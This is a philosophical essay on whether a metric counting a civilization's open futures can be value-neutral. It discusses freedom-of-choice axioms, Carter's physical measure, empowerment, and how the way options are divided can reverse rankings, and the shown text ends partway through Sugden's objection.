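# Can a count of a civilization's remaining futures be value-neutral?

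## Options, counts and kinds of neutrality

An option set is the collection of futures or actions still open to a person, a group or a civilization. An option metric is any rule that ranks or scores option sets by how much choice they contain. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules since at least 1990 under the heading "freedom of choice", mostly for the choices of individuals. The same idea appears in writing about humanity's long-term future, where the options are whole histories that a civilization could still have. In both settings, some people have hoped for a metric that takes no side on which options are good. Whether one can exist is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "takes no side" means.

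### Why keep futures open, and why measure them neutrally

The usual motive for keeping options open is uncertainty about what is good. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research organization Forethought in January 2026, compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. He and Toby Ord have both urged humanity to take this approach. MacAskill's aim is to avoid "value lock-in", the very long persistence of one set of values, according to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of one of his books.

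The comparison with the teenager is a bit weaker than it seems. A teenager can learn roughly which lives are possible from adults who have lived them, and can see that schooling helps with most of those lives. No older civilization has shown humanity its possible futures, so someone has to list them before anyone can tell how many a given plan preserves.

Still, the basic reasoning is sound. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, describes someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel. That person may be wrong, so other means of transport have some value as insurance against the mistake. Anyone who keeps options open for this reason will want to know how much insurance each course of action provides, and a metric that already ranks futures by goodness is little help. Suppose its designer thinks art matters most and therefore counts only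 the futures in which art flourishes. A person who is unsure about art cannot learn from the resulting score how well placed they would be if art turned out to matter little.

Disagreement between people supplies further reasons. Garnett's subject is the liberal state, which has to compare the liberties of citizens who hold different values, and Garnett collects five reasons for it to do so neutrally:

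- The state's judgements about value may be mistaken.
- Even true judgements about value do not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them in practice.
- Everyone stands to gain from what others discover by living differently.
- Acting on one's own values is part of a flourishing life.
- It is illegitimate to make people submit to force for reasons that they reasonably reject.

The points about error, challenge and experiment apply almost unchanged to a civilization choosing among futures. Autonomy and the limits of force apply less easily, because they concern how a state treats its citizens, and a civilization does not obviously have one life to live by its own judgement. Garnett also thinks the five reasons support neutrality over a substantial range of disputes, but not all of them, so a person can accept all five reasons and still hold that some judgements of value are secure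 enough to use.

### Two plans, two counts

A hypothetical civilization has to choose between two plans. Plan A leaves four futures open. Three are world federations that differ only in their capital (Nairobi, Geneva or Singapore), and the fourth is a permanent dictatorship. Plan B leaves three open: the Geneva federation, a network of independent cities, and scattered rural communities.

The simplest metric is the plain count, which gives every listed option the same weight. It puts plan A ahead, 4 to 3. But if the location of the capital does not matter, the three federations are one future under three descriptions. Plan A then leaves two futures open and plan B still leaves three, so the plain count puts plan B ahead, even though neither plan has changed.

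Individuation is deciding whether two descriptions pick out one option or two. Grain is how finely a description divides the possible futures. A list with separate entries for a world federation with its capital in Nairobi and one with its capital in Geneva has a finer grain than a list with a single entry for "world federation". A finer grain never lowers a plan's count, since splitting one future into several removes none, but it can raise one plan's count more than another's. Splitting the federation by capital adds two futures to plan A and none to plan B, which is enough to reverse their order.

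The formal literature starts with a given set of options. Its basic object is what Bervoets and other economists call an opportunity set, the set of all options from which a person will choose. Ryan's survey slides, *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012), set out the standard framework, in which X is a non-empty, finite set of options and Z is the collection of all non-empty subsets of X. Each member of Z is an opportunity set, and the theorist's task is to rank them.

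In the example, the two plans together mention six different futures (the Geneva federation is on both lists), so X has six members and Z has 2⁶ − 1 = 63, including plans A and B. If the capitals do not matter, X has four members and Z has fifteen. Ryan introduces X with "We take this as given." That is a reasonable way to begin a piece of mathematics, but it means the axioms for ranking Z apply only after someone has decided whether X has six members or four.

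### What every metric has to settle

Anyone who builds an option metric has to make four choices, whether or not they notice making them:

- How to divide the futures, which is the matter of individuation and grain.
- Which futures to admit to the list. Plan A scores its four only if a permanent dictatorship belongs there.
- How much weight to give each one. Equal weights are a choice like any other, and the alternatives include weighting a future by its worth or by how little it resembles the rest.
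- Whose options to add up, since a future that is open to a civilization may be closed to most of the people in it.

Admission also raises the question of what "open" means, because many philosophers of freedom use a notion too narrow for a civilization. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, describes political liberty as the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others. On this view, someone who cannot jump more than ten feet into the air lacks an ability but has lost no liberty. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, draws the same distinction using a blocked road, which a driver is unfree to pass if workers blocked it but merely unable to pass if a landslide did.

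This makes sense when the complaint is about what people do to each other. It fits a whole civilization badly, because a civilization's futures mostly close for reasons other than outside interference. A future ruled out by an asteroid is as unavailable as one ruled out by a tyrant. So a metric for civilizations will normally need the broader notion that every inability counts, whatever its source. Huseynli calls this the all-inclusive view and rejects it for individuals.

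### Specific and non-specific value

Most of the literature on why the amount of choice should matter, over and above the particular things on offer, uses a distinction from the political philosopher Ian Carter. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, Carter (1995) distinguishes two things people mean when they say that someone has freedom. They may mean that the person is free to do some particular thing, or that the person has a certain amount of freedom overall.

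Each has a corresponding kind of value. Specific value is the worth of being able to do one particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street. Non-specific value is the worth of having options, regardless of what they are. If the Geneva federation would be a fine place to live, then access to it has specific value. If having another option is also worth something to a civilization, whatever that option is, then the same access has non-specific value too.

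The best-known illustration comes from Berlin's account of the liberal tradition that runs through John Stuart Mill. Berlin writes that it wrongs a person to block "every door but one, no matter how noble the prospect upon which it opens". On the view he describes, the person loses something however much specific value the remaining door has.

Berlin's argument is different from the insurance argument. If a civilization learned for certain which future was best, it would no longer need insurance, and the other futures would lose the value they had as insurance. The wrong that Berlin describes would remain, because it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken about which future is best.

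Berlin finds a similar split in Mill. He thinks Mill confuses the claim that non-interference is good in itself with the claim that truth and original characters can emerge only where people are free. The second claim is empirical, and Berlin doubts the evidence for it, because integrity and love of truth seem to have grown at least as often in severe communities, such as those of the Puritan Calvinists of Scotland and New England. Arguments that open futures help a civilization discover what is good can be doubted in the same way, so they need evidence that more options lead to better discoveries.

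Non-specific value is the reason to have an option metric. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), Carter argues that if a set of freedoms has value simply as freedom, its value must depend partly on how much freedom it contains, which requires a measure. Someone who cared only about specific value could skip the measure and just ask how good the available futures are.

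"How much" is easy to confuse with related questions, though. Garnett imagines two people who each have a bag of apples. One can ask who has more apples, who has the greater variety, and whose apples are more valuable, and having better apples does not mean having more of them. One can also ask who is better off for apples overall, and Garnett says this depends on why people want apples. A civilization comparing plan A with plan B faces the same four questions, and a metric that is right for one may be wrong for the others.

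### Value-free, value-neutral, value-independent

People who call a measure neutral may mean any of three properties, which Carter (2015) distinguished in work on the analysis of political concepts. *Ethical detachment in defining freedom* (van der Bijl, 2019) quotes and examines Carter's definitions.

A concept is value-free when its definition contains no evaluative term. The philosopher Hillel Steiner's account of unfreedom is an example: a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action would make doing it impossible. Huseynli contrasts this kind of definition with that of Murray Rothbard, an anarcho-capitalist, who defines freedom as the absence of invasion of anyone's person or property. Rothbard's definition builds in a theory of who has a right to what, so nobody can ever be unfree to trespass, and the society Rothbard favours is the freest by definition. Counting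 only a civilization's "worthwhile" futures would build in a value judgement in the same way.

Some words are harder to classify as evaluative or value-free. In van der Bijl's reading of Carter, "cruel" always expresses a value judgment, whereas "slobber" describes a way of eating that many people happen to find disgusting, so only "slobber" could appear in a value-free definition. The "permanent dictatorship" in plan A is probably more like "slobber", because it describes who rules and for how long, and an admirer of dictators could use it too.

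A concept is value-neutral when using it does not imply that any one of a given set of ethical views is better than the others. Carter's example is a formula from the philosopher Gerald MacCallum, on which freedom is always the freedom of some agent, from some obstacle, to do or become something. Defenders of the free market and defenders of redistribution can both state their case in this form by filling in different obstacles. Neutrality is relative to a list of views, and it comes in degrees because the list can be longer or shorter. Value-freeness does not come in degrees, because a definition either contains an evaluative term or doesn't. According to van der Bijl, Carter thinks no concept can be neutral among all conceivable ethical views.

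Either property can occur without the other. Carter considers John Rawls's conception of justice as equal liberty neutral among the otherwise opposed theories that share it, even though its terms are openly evaluative. Conversely, a rule that counts only futures containing a world federation would use no evaluative words. But anyone who took the score as a measure of how much choice a civilization had left would be siding with federalists against people who would rather live in independent cities.

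A concept is value-independent when one can justify its definition on explanatory grounds, without appealing to ethical values. Van der Bijl uses lions as an example. A zoologist can define lions by their DNA and defend that definition without any opinion on what is good.

An option metric will hardly ever be value-independent, since people want one for ethical reasons like the five that Garnett lists. It can still be value-free. Carter pictures an ethical theory as a dome, with a very general idea such as goodness at the top and, at the bottom, a ring of concepts that rest directly on observable facts and are "defined empirically but used evaluatively". Carter's own measure of freedom, which adds up the physical changes a person could bring about, belongs in that ring, and Carter readily gives ethical reasons for choosing it. Garnett makes the related point that a state's policy can be neutral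 between citizens' values even if the argument for having neutral policies is not.

Authors use "value-neutral" in different ways. In Carter and Costella's interview, Carter says that his earlier work used "value-neutral" for what he now calls "value-free". Radoilska, in *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence*, finds that the philosopher Matthew Kramer's "value-neutral" also seems close to Carter's "value-free", since Kramer means that people can check whether a thesis holds without making any ethical judgement. A writer who calls a metric "neutral" may therefore be claiming only that its definition contains no evaluative words, which is much easier to achieve than neutrality between rival views.

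The plain count of plan A and plan B is value-free on either listing, because it uses only numbers and descriptive terms such as "capital" and "federation". Whether it is also value-neutral depends on which views are being considered, and in particular on whether they include the view that the capital's location matters.

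## The case for counting every option equally

A rule can be value-free and still be a poor way to rank plans. For example, someone could rank them by the number of vowels in their descriptions without any evaluative terms. The plain count has better support, most famously from a theorem. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible-looking axioms for ranking option sets and proved that only the plain count satisfies them all.

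### Three axioms that force a count

Write P ≿ Q for "option set P offers at least as much freedom of choice as option set Q", P ≻ Q if P offers strictly more, and P ~ Q if the two offer the same amount. The theorem assumes that this relation is transitive and that every set ties with itself. It does not assume that every two sets are comparable. The axioms, as van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, presents them, are roughly these:

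- Indifference between no-choice situations: for any options x and y, {x} ~ {y}.
- Strict monotonicity: for any two different options x and y, {x, y} ≻ {y}.
- Independence: if x belongs to neither P nor Q, then P ≿ Q if and only if P ∪ {x} ≿ Q ∪ {x}.

The two-plan example shows how they work together. Let N, G and S be the federations with capitals in Nairobi, Geneva and Singapore, D the dictatorship, C the network of cities and V the scattered rural communities. Plan A is {N, G, S, D} and plan B is {G, C, V}.

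By indifference, {S} ~ {V}, and adding N to both sides gives {N, S} ~ {N, V}. Also by indifference, {N} ~ {C}, and adding V to both sides gives {N, V} ~ {C, V}. So {N, S} ~ {C, V}. Monotonicity gives {N, D} ≻ {N}, and adding S to both sides gives {N, S, D} ≻ {N, S}, so {N, S, D} ≻ {C, V}. Adding G to both sides ranks plan A above plan B. The derivation uses no information about what life under the dictatorship would be like.

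The general proof uses the same moves. This version slightly shortens the one that Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives:

1. Sets of equal size tie. For sets with one member, this is the indifference axiom. Suppose it holds for all sets with n − 1 members, and take two different sets P and Q with n members each. If they share an option c, remove it from both. What remains has n − 1 members on each side, so it ties, and by independence the tie survives when c goes back in. If P and Q share nothing, swap one member of P for a member of Q and call the result R. Since R shares an option with P and another with Q, P ~ R and R ~ Q, so P ~ Q by transitivity.
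2. An extra option always adds freedom. Take a set P, an option x outside it and any option a inside it. Monotonicity gives {a, x} ≻ {a}. Now add the other members of P to both sides, one at a time. Independence preserves the strict ranking at every step, which ends at P ∪ {x} ≻ P.
3. Larger sets rank higher. If P has more members than Q, pick a subset P′ of P that is the same size as Q. Sets of equal size tie, so P′ ~ Q. Each option in P but outside P′ adds freedom, so P ≻ P′. Hence P ≻ Q.

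So P ≿ Q exactly when P has at least as many members as Q. Foster points out that completeness, the property that every pair of sets can be compared, follows from the axioms and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

This is an advantage over the most cautious alternative, set inclusion, under which P offers more than Q only if P contains everything in Q and something else. The example's 63 option sets form 1,953 pairs, and inclusion ranks only 602 of them, about 31%. It cannot rank plans A and B, because each contains a future that the other lacks.

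### What each axiom assumes

According to van Hees, the indifference axiom ranks all one-option sets equally because none of them offers any choice. A civilization locked into the dictatorship would then tie with one locked into the Geneva federation. That is reasonable as a claim about how much choice they have left, though it would sound outrageous if it were about how well off they are.

It is less obviously right as a claim about freedom. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that economists tend to conflate freedom with freedom of choice, and that a person can have or gain either one without the other. If two people each have only one course of action, neither has a choice, but one person's course may involve much more freedom of movement. Anyone who uses the theorem therefore has to apply it to choice rather than to freedom in general.

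Strict monotonicity assumes that an additional option always adds some freedom, however bad the option is. Plenty of people would deny that the prospect of a permanent dictatorship adds any, but Foster shows that a much weaker assumption is almost enough. If we require only that adding a second option to a single one never reduces freedom, the other two axioms, indifference and independence, leave just two possible rankings, the plain count and a trivial ranking on which all option sets tie. Anyone who accepts these axioms and believes that at least one option set offers more freedom than another must therefore rank by counting.

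Independence assumes that an option contributes the same amount whatever it joins. Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", and van Hees reports that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, because the rule is too crude to accept and so at least one axiom must be rejected. They blamed independence because it ignores how alike options are, so that a red car adds as much to a blue car as it adds to a train. Van Hees supports this objection with a small proof that counting satisfies similarity-sensitive versions of the axiom only if every two options are equally unlike each other.

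Foster blames the indifference axiom instead. Independence contains two claims, one about adding a shared option to two sets and one about removing it, and Foster objects only to the one about removal. Without that claim, and with the weaker form of monotonicity, the axioms also allow capped counts, in which extra options stop mattering once a set has k options. Plans A and B tie if the cap is three or less, and plan A wins if it is higher. Since the results stay this close to counting even when the other axioms are so weak, Foster concludes that indifference between one-option sets is mainly responsible for them.

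That argument depends on the claim about adding, which Foster treats as beyond dispute. The example of the cars challenges that claim. A train and a blue car tie, but adding a red car to each should break the tie. Which axiom people blame therefore depends partly on what they think is wrong with counting. Those who think it neglects variety have to give up independence, while those who think it neglects worth have to give up indifference. Without indifference, a score could still be a sum with one term per option, but the terms could differ.

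### Counting when nobody knows what is best

A separate argument for the plain count does not depend on any of these axioms and fits the insurance motive for keeping futures open. In 1995, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning probabilities to the preferences a person might turn out to have, and scoring a set of options by the expected value of its best member. Foster notes that this score can reduce to the plain count if every possible preference ordering is equally likely.

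The reason is symmetry. If all 720 orderings of the six futures are equally likely, nothing distinguishes one future from another, so what we should expect from a set of futures depends only on its size. For example, the chance that the best of the six futures is still available is 4/6 under plan A and 3/6 under plan B.

This is probably the most useful argument for anyone who wants a count because they don't trust their own values, but it requires a great deal of distrust. Few people think that a permanent dictatorship is as likely as the Geneva federation to be the best of the six, and anyone who thinks it less likely has a reason to give it less weight. The argument also takes its list of futures as given. If the capitals don't matter and the list has four futures, the chances are 2/4 under plan A and 3/4 under plan B.

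### Why worth should stay out of the measure

Carter argues in *A measure of freedom* (1999) that freedom has non-specific value, and that weighting options by their worth cannot account for this value. This reason for excluding worth does not depend on ignorance.

Suppose a metric weights each future from 0 to 10 for its worth and adds the weights. One civilization has a single future left, with a weight of 10. Another has three, each with a weight of 3. The metric puts the first civilization ahead, 10 to 9, although it has nothing left to choose between. This may well rank their prospects correctly, but it is wrong as a measure of how much choice each has.

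In the interview with Carter and Costella, Carter agrees with the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka that if a measure of freedom weights options by their worth, "overall freedom" becomes redundant, because it adds nothing to the values of the specific freedoms. Dworkin and Kymlicka conclude that the idea of overall freedom is redundant, but Carter concludes that weighting by worth was the mistake. Someone who denies that options have any non-specific value can accept all of Carter's reasoning and still side with Dworkin and Kymlicka.

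Carter also argues that someone who builds a theory of rights into the definition of freedom, as Rothbard does, cannot then defend that theory by appeal to freedom. Carter thinks Dworkin and Robert Nozick, who disagree sharply about redistribution, both define freedom in terms of their own theories of justice, so neither can appeal to freedom to show where the other goes wrong. Similarly, a federalist who recommends a world constitution because it keeps many futures open needs a measure that does not already favour federations.

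Matthew Kramer has tried to combine the two approaches by measuring the physical extent of the actions available to a person and then applying multipliers for their value. He restricts the multipliers to values that freedom serves regardless of what a person is free to do. Carter is unpersuaded because the multipliers still depend on how valuable it is to be free to do particular things.

In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) agrees that the quality of a person's options does not affect how much freedom the person has, but holds that it does affect how valuable that freedom is in itself. Carter instead equates freedom's value as freedom with its extent. If Cote is right, a value-free metric could measure the amount of choice correctly and still be a poor guide to how much the loss of a future matters.

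Carter's conclusion that weights should not track worth also does not imply that they should be equal. Carter says in the interview that being value-free and using a simple count are logically independent, and does not exactly favour simple counting. Carter instead offers a measure with physical units.

### Steiner's ratio and Carter's grid

An attempt by Hillel Steiner came first. Steiner (1983), in *How Free*, asks, among other things, whether a dirt farmer in the Appalachians really has more liberty than an inmate of a well-appointed modern prison. Steiner's formula for answering such questions, as Huseynli sets it out, is

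freedom = F / (F + U),

where F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U is the number that the person is unfree to perform. Huseynli's example is a man who wants to visit a museum that opens only on weekdays. If the unit is a day, he has five freedoms and two unfreedoms, and his score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

For the six futures, the formula gives plan A 4/6 and plan B 3/6 if human decisions close the futures that each plan lacks. F + U is six for both plans, so the ratio ranks them the same way the plain count does. If an asteroid had closed the missing futures, U would be zero under Steiner's definition of unfreedom. Both plans would then score 1, so a civilization would have to use the all-inclusive view instead.

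The formula still needs a list of actions, and Carter offers a way to produce one without asking anybody what matters. Carter treats space and time as a fixed grid of equal, finite regions, and measures a person's freedom by working out which regions their body and the objects they use could occupy, and which ones other people prevent them from occupying. Each region counts the same, whatever a person might do there. A jailer can make a prisoner unfree to unlock a door by tying the prisoner's hands or by taking away the key. Either way, some movements of hand and key through the grid can no longer happen.

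Making this work means dealing with several threats of infinity.

One problem is that the same action can be described in endlessly many ways. Writing on a piece of paper may also be doing homework, or studying. If each description named a separate action, everyone would have infinitely many freedoms. Carter follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in treating an action as a particular event with a location in space and time, so one movement is one action, however many descriptions fit it. In the two-plan example, this provides a way to tell options apart, which the plain count lacks. A history with a world capital in Nairobi puts people and buildings in different places from a history with the capital in Geneva, so these are different options whether or not anyone cares about the difference. But "a world federation" and "the end of national sovereignty" may describe the same history, in which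 case they count as one option.

Garnett objects with the case of a prisoner whose door opens only to the code 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, which the prisoner does not know. Nobody stops the prisoner from pressing those keys. Since pressing them and opening the door are the same action, Carter seems committed to the odd view that the prisoner is free to leave. Huseynli replies that the measure should include probabilities. With a single try, the prisoner has a one in ten million chance of entering the right code, and so is free to leave only to that degree. This verdict is sensible, but the probability reflects what the prisoner doesn't know rather than any physical obstacle, so a measure that relies on it is no longer purely physical.

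The next problem is that space and time are infinitely divisible, so any movement contains infinitely many smaller ones. Huseynli compares two men. Jones is a prisoner in a straitjacket who can move only a thumb, and Smith can do everything a free man normally can except move his broken thumb. If each has infinitely many movements available, neither counts as freer. Carter's solution is to fix a finite unit smaller than any movement of interest. Here, the unit would have to be small enough to register a thumb's movement, and Smith would then count as far freer than Jones.

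Garnett calls this ad hoc. Carter describes smaller units as giving a better approximation, and Garnett asks what they are supposed to approximate. Huseynli concedes that there is no independent reason to prefer one unit to another but argues that it hardly matters, because nobody could fiddle the result without choosing an absurd unit. (If the unit were the whole galaxy, Smith and Jones would be equally free.)

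Huseynli is right about Smith and Jones, but rankings are less secure in closer cases. One prisoner might have a corridor 12 metres long and half a metre wide, and another a cell 3 metres square. On a grid of 3-metre squares, the corridor touches four squares and the cell only one. On a grid of half-metre squares, the corridor has 24 and the cell has 36, so the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The example also suggests a reply to Garnett. As the squares shrink further, the ratio of the counts settles at the ratio of the floor areas, 6 to 9, which is a perfectly good quantity to approximate.

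Consequences raise a similar problem, since the effects of an action may go on forever. Carter counts only those that the best-informed person could foresee at the time, weighted by their probability. Garnett finds this ad hoc as well, because ignorance does not otherwise limit freedom on Carter's account. Huseynli defends it as a practical measure, using Steiner's analogy of a doctor who calls a patient healthy even though the patient might have a disease unknown to medicine. The argument is persuasive for a person's freedom over the next year, but much less so for a civilization, whose futures consist almost entirely of remote consequences. Counting only what anyone can now foresee would leave out most of what a count of long-term futures is meant to cover.

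Finally, Carter counts combinations of actions rather than single actions. In the interview, Carter favours aggregating over "expected sets of conjunctively unprevented options", which means sets of actions that nobody would stop the person from performing together, weighted by probability. The reason is clearest with threats. Suppose a government will jail anyone who attends a protest today, and a woman would like to protest today and visit her sister tomorrow. She can still do either one, so a list of single actions shows no loss. But the threat prevents her from doing both, which leaves three of the four possible combinations (both, either one alone, or neither), so counting combinations gives her 3/4.

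A list of projects can therefore be misleading about how many futures a civilization has. A civilization with the resources to settle Mars or rebuild its cities, but not both, has fewer futures than one that could do both, even though their lists contain the same two projects. A list of whole histories avoids this error, because each history contains only things that can happen together.

Carter thinks that the resulting comparisons agree with ordinary judgements about freedom better than one might expect. Robert Sugden objects that no metric for action is neutral, but Carter needs this one only to be value-free. The physical measure would not give plans A and B the scores 4 and 3, because "scattered rural communities" covers an enormous number of physically different histories, with people moving about in all sorts of ways, while a dictatorship that kept most people indoors would cover far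 fewer. Plan B could easily score higher. Carter's reasoning supports giving equal weight to physical possibilities, but not to the handful of headings under which someone has grouped them.

### Empowerment

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) developed a different kind of count in *Empowerment* while looking for a way to guide artificial agents without designing a new goal for every task. They began by observing that very different advantages often amount to having more options. More sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, and more money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available.

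Klyubin and colleagues see two defects in the obvious way to measure this, which is to count the available actions. Different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Their test world, an infinite grid, illustrates the first defect. At each step, an agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Four steps allow 5⁴ = 625 sequences of actions, but these end in only 41 different cells.

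They therefore borrow a quantity from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treat the agent's actions as the message sent and the later state of its sensors as the message received. Let a be a sequence of n actions, s the state of the agent's sensors when the sequence ends, and p(s|a) the probability that a leads to s. If the agent picks its sequences with probabilities p(a), then p(s) is the overall probability of ending in s, and the mutual information between actions and sensor states is

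I = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a and s. This is the number of bits that the sensor state reveals, on average, about what the agent did. Empowerment is the largest value that I can take over all ways of setting the probabilities p(a). Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

When every action has a certain result, empowerment is a count of the sensor states the agent can reach, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the agent can reach k states. Each p(s|a) is then 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the uncertainty about which state will occur, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). This is largest when the k states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing one action sequence for each state and giving each sequence a probability of 1/k. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ k. An agent on the grid that could sense its exact position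 would have log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits, over four steps.

Suppose a civilization could steer with certainty into any future on its list and tell which one it had reached. Plan A would then give it log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and plan B would give it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. This ranking matches the plain count because log₂ k rises with k. A civilization with one future left has log₂ 1 = 0 bits whatever that future is, as the indifference axiom requires.

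Empowerment improves on the plain count when control is imperfect. Suppose a civilization can aim for a federation or for independent cities, but one time in ten it ends up with the one it didn't aim for. The plain count of its futures is 2, but its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, roughly equivalent to 1.4 fully reliable options. If it missed half the time, its empowerment would be zero, because its choice would not affect the outcome. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, describes the aim as quantifying how far an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". For a civilization whose plans often go wrong, that seems closer to what people want to know than how many futures are possible.

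Empowerment leaves out a lot, some of it by design. It ignores whether a capability is useful. Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent in total darkness that can produce a flash of light. Its empowerment is higher if it keeps both its eyes and the flash, even if seeing the flash does it no good. The measure also ignores effects that the agent cannot perceive. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment unless the patient detects the result, directly or indirectly. In its basic form, the measure uses only the sensors' state at the end of the n steps, so two histories that converge by then count as one, however much they differed earlier (Klyubin and colleagues allow for using the whole sequence of readings instead). It is also defined for one agent with one set of sensors, while a civilization has billions of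 people who want different things. Other researchers have since built metrics of human power to replace it.

The choice of sensors also determines which futures count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result for a sensor that registers only which page is showing, but different results for one that also registers hand movement. The comparison between the two plans depends on the sensor in the same way. If the sensor registers where the world capital is, plan A has 2 bits and plan B has 1.58. If it registers only the form of government, the three federations count as one, so plan A drops to 1 bit and falls behind plan B.

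## The case that any list of options already takes a side

The ranking of plans A and B has reversed every time the description of their futures changed, whether someone ignored the capitals or swapped one sensor for another. It is easy to prove that we can put either of any two option sets ahead by choosing how to divide up the futures, unless one set contains everything in the other.

### Splitting can put either plan ahead

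Take two option sets, P and Q, each of which contains something that the other lacks. Let p be an option found only in P, and split it into m versions, all of them open. If |P| stands for the number of options in P, the split raises P's count from |P| to |P| − 1 + m. Q's count stays where it was, because p was never in Q. So P becomes the larger set as soon as

m > |Q| − |P| + 1.

An option found only in Q will do the same for Q.

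In the two-plan example, someone who favours plan B needs to divide one of its futures into m parts, where m is greater than 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. They could divide the network of independent cities into three, according to whether the cities share one currency, use several or use none, which gives plan B five futures to plan A's four. A supporter of plan A could then divide the dictatorship according to which of four families holds power, which gives plan A seven futures to plan B's five. Neither person has said anything false, and both could keep dividing futures in this way.

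Re-dividing the options can't reverse the ranking when P contains everything in Q and something more. Splitting a shared option adds equally to both counts, and splitting one of P's extra options raises only P's count. Merging options can make the counts equal, but it can't put Q ahead. Set inclusion therefore gives the only rankings that no re-division can reverse. Inclusion can't rank more than two thirds of the pairs in the example, and the order of those pairs depends on how somebody divided the futures.

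Even inclusion depends on how finely the list divides futures. The proof assumes that a plan that leaves an option open leaves every version of it open, which is rarely true of real plans. The Geneva federation is open under both plans, but plan A might lead there within ten years and plan B only after a century. On a list that records dates, these are two different futures, and the plans no longer share any. If each future on the list is a complete history, it includes which plan the civilization chose. No future is then open under two rival plans, so neither plan's set of futures ever contains the other's.

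Inclusion can still compare a civilization with its own past, because every history that remains open after a decision was also open before it. This comparison can show that a decision closed something. But a person choosing between two plans wants to know which would close more, and the comparison doesn't help with that.

One natural repair is to divide an option's weight among its versions, so that a federation with a weight of 1 becomes three federations with a weight of 1/3 each. Further splitting then leaves the totals unchanged. But people still have to agree on the original list, because the repair preserves whatever ranking that list implied. If they start with six futures of equal weight, plan A will always lead 4 to 3, but if they start with four, plan B will always lead 3 to 2.

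### Continuous ranges

Perhaps the trouble comes from dividing the future into discrete options, and the range of a continuous quantity would have a natural size. To test this, suppose a civilization's population could settle anywhere between 1 billion and 100 billion, and some decision rules out everything above 10 billion. How much of the range does the decision remove?

By headcount, the range from 1 to 100 billion people is 99 billion wide, and the decision removes the 90 billion above 10 billion, or 91%. By order of magnitude, the range covers two steps (1 to 10 billion and 10 to 100 billion), and the decision removes one of them, or 50%. By land per person, the decision removes only 9%. If each person's share is one unit at 100 billion people, it is 10 units at 10 billion and 100 units at 1 billion, so the decision removes the shares between 1 and 10 units, which is 9 units out of 99.

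All three scales are value-free and describe exactly the same futures, but people would have different reasons for using them. Headcount suits someone who thinks a future is better the more happy lives it contains. Orders of magnitude suit someone who thinks each doubling matters about as much as the last, and land per person suits someone who cares about wilderness or uncrowded living. So the choice between 91% and 9% can easily reflect a disagreement about what is good, even though nobody has used an evaluative word.

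The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy would keep the population between 1 and 10 billion, and another would keep it between 20 and 100 billion. Measured by headcount, the second leaves far more open, with a range of 80 billion compared with 9 billion. Measured by order of magnitude, the first leaves more open, with a range of 1 compared with about 0.7. The ranking of any two ranges can be reversed this way if neither contains the other. Each range has a stretch that the other lacks, and a scale that spreads out that stretch enough will make the range containing it the longer one, just as splitting an option enlarges a set.

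Being ignorant about the future doesn't give us a reason to prefer one scale over another. Suppose someone knows only that the eventual population will be between 1 billion and 100 billion. If they spread their confidence evenly over headcounts, they will be 91% sure that it will exceed 10 billion, but if they spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, they will be only 50% sure. Anyone who argues that people with no idea what is best should weight all options equally must therefore first say which scale to use.

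### Looking for a natural grain

Formal work on freedom does restrict the list in one way. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on one such theory, begins with a finite set of all "mutually exclusive" options. This prevents double counting by ruling out a list that contains both "a world federation" and "a world federation governed from Geneva", since one history could be both. But the list of six futures and the list of four both meet this requirement, so it doesn't determine how finely to divide the futures.

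A more ambitious idea is to let the agent's own abilities determine how finely options are divided. Huseynli discusses Garnett's earlier proposal that a measure of freedom count only the most specific things a person can do. An ordinary person cannot be in Hyde Park only at 32.004 seconds past 9:07. The closest they can get is to leap in through the gate and out again, which takes about three seconds. That visit therefore counts as one option, and the infinitely many instants within it add no further options.

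This would take the choice away from the measurer, but Huseynli doubts that it succeeds. A sprinter like Usain Bolt might make the visit in two seconds, so comparing him with an ordinary visitor requires a common unit, and the natural one is the smallest that the measurer happens to be interested in. Carter's grid depends on the measurer's interests in the same way.

For a civilization, the proposal has a worse problem than comparison. Suppose one plan leaves people able to control only twenty street lamps, each of which they can permanently switch on or off. They can bring about 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different futures. A plan that left them a choice among a million political systems, but no lamps, would score lower. What people can do is a matter of fact, so this result doesn't depend on a preference for lamps. But hardly anyone who wanted to keep the future open would accept it, because they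 would think the lamps don't matter much.

### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that no cleverer definition will solve this. Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, agrees with Carter that opportunity is valuable as such, and argues that it is nevertheless impossible to measure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To measure how much opportunity different sets offer, someone has to impose a conceptual structure on the options.
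2. A structure that isn't arbitrary has to rest on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want to choose.
3. Part of the value of opportunity lies in the room it gives people to develop in ways of their own, which may be neither normal nor what others think reasonable.
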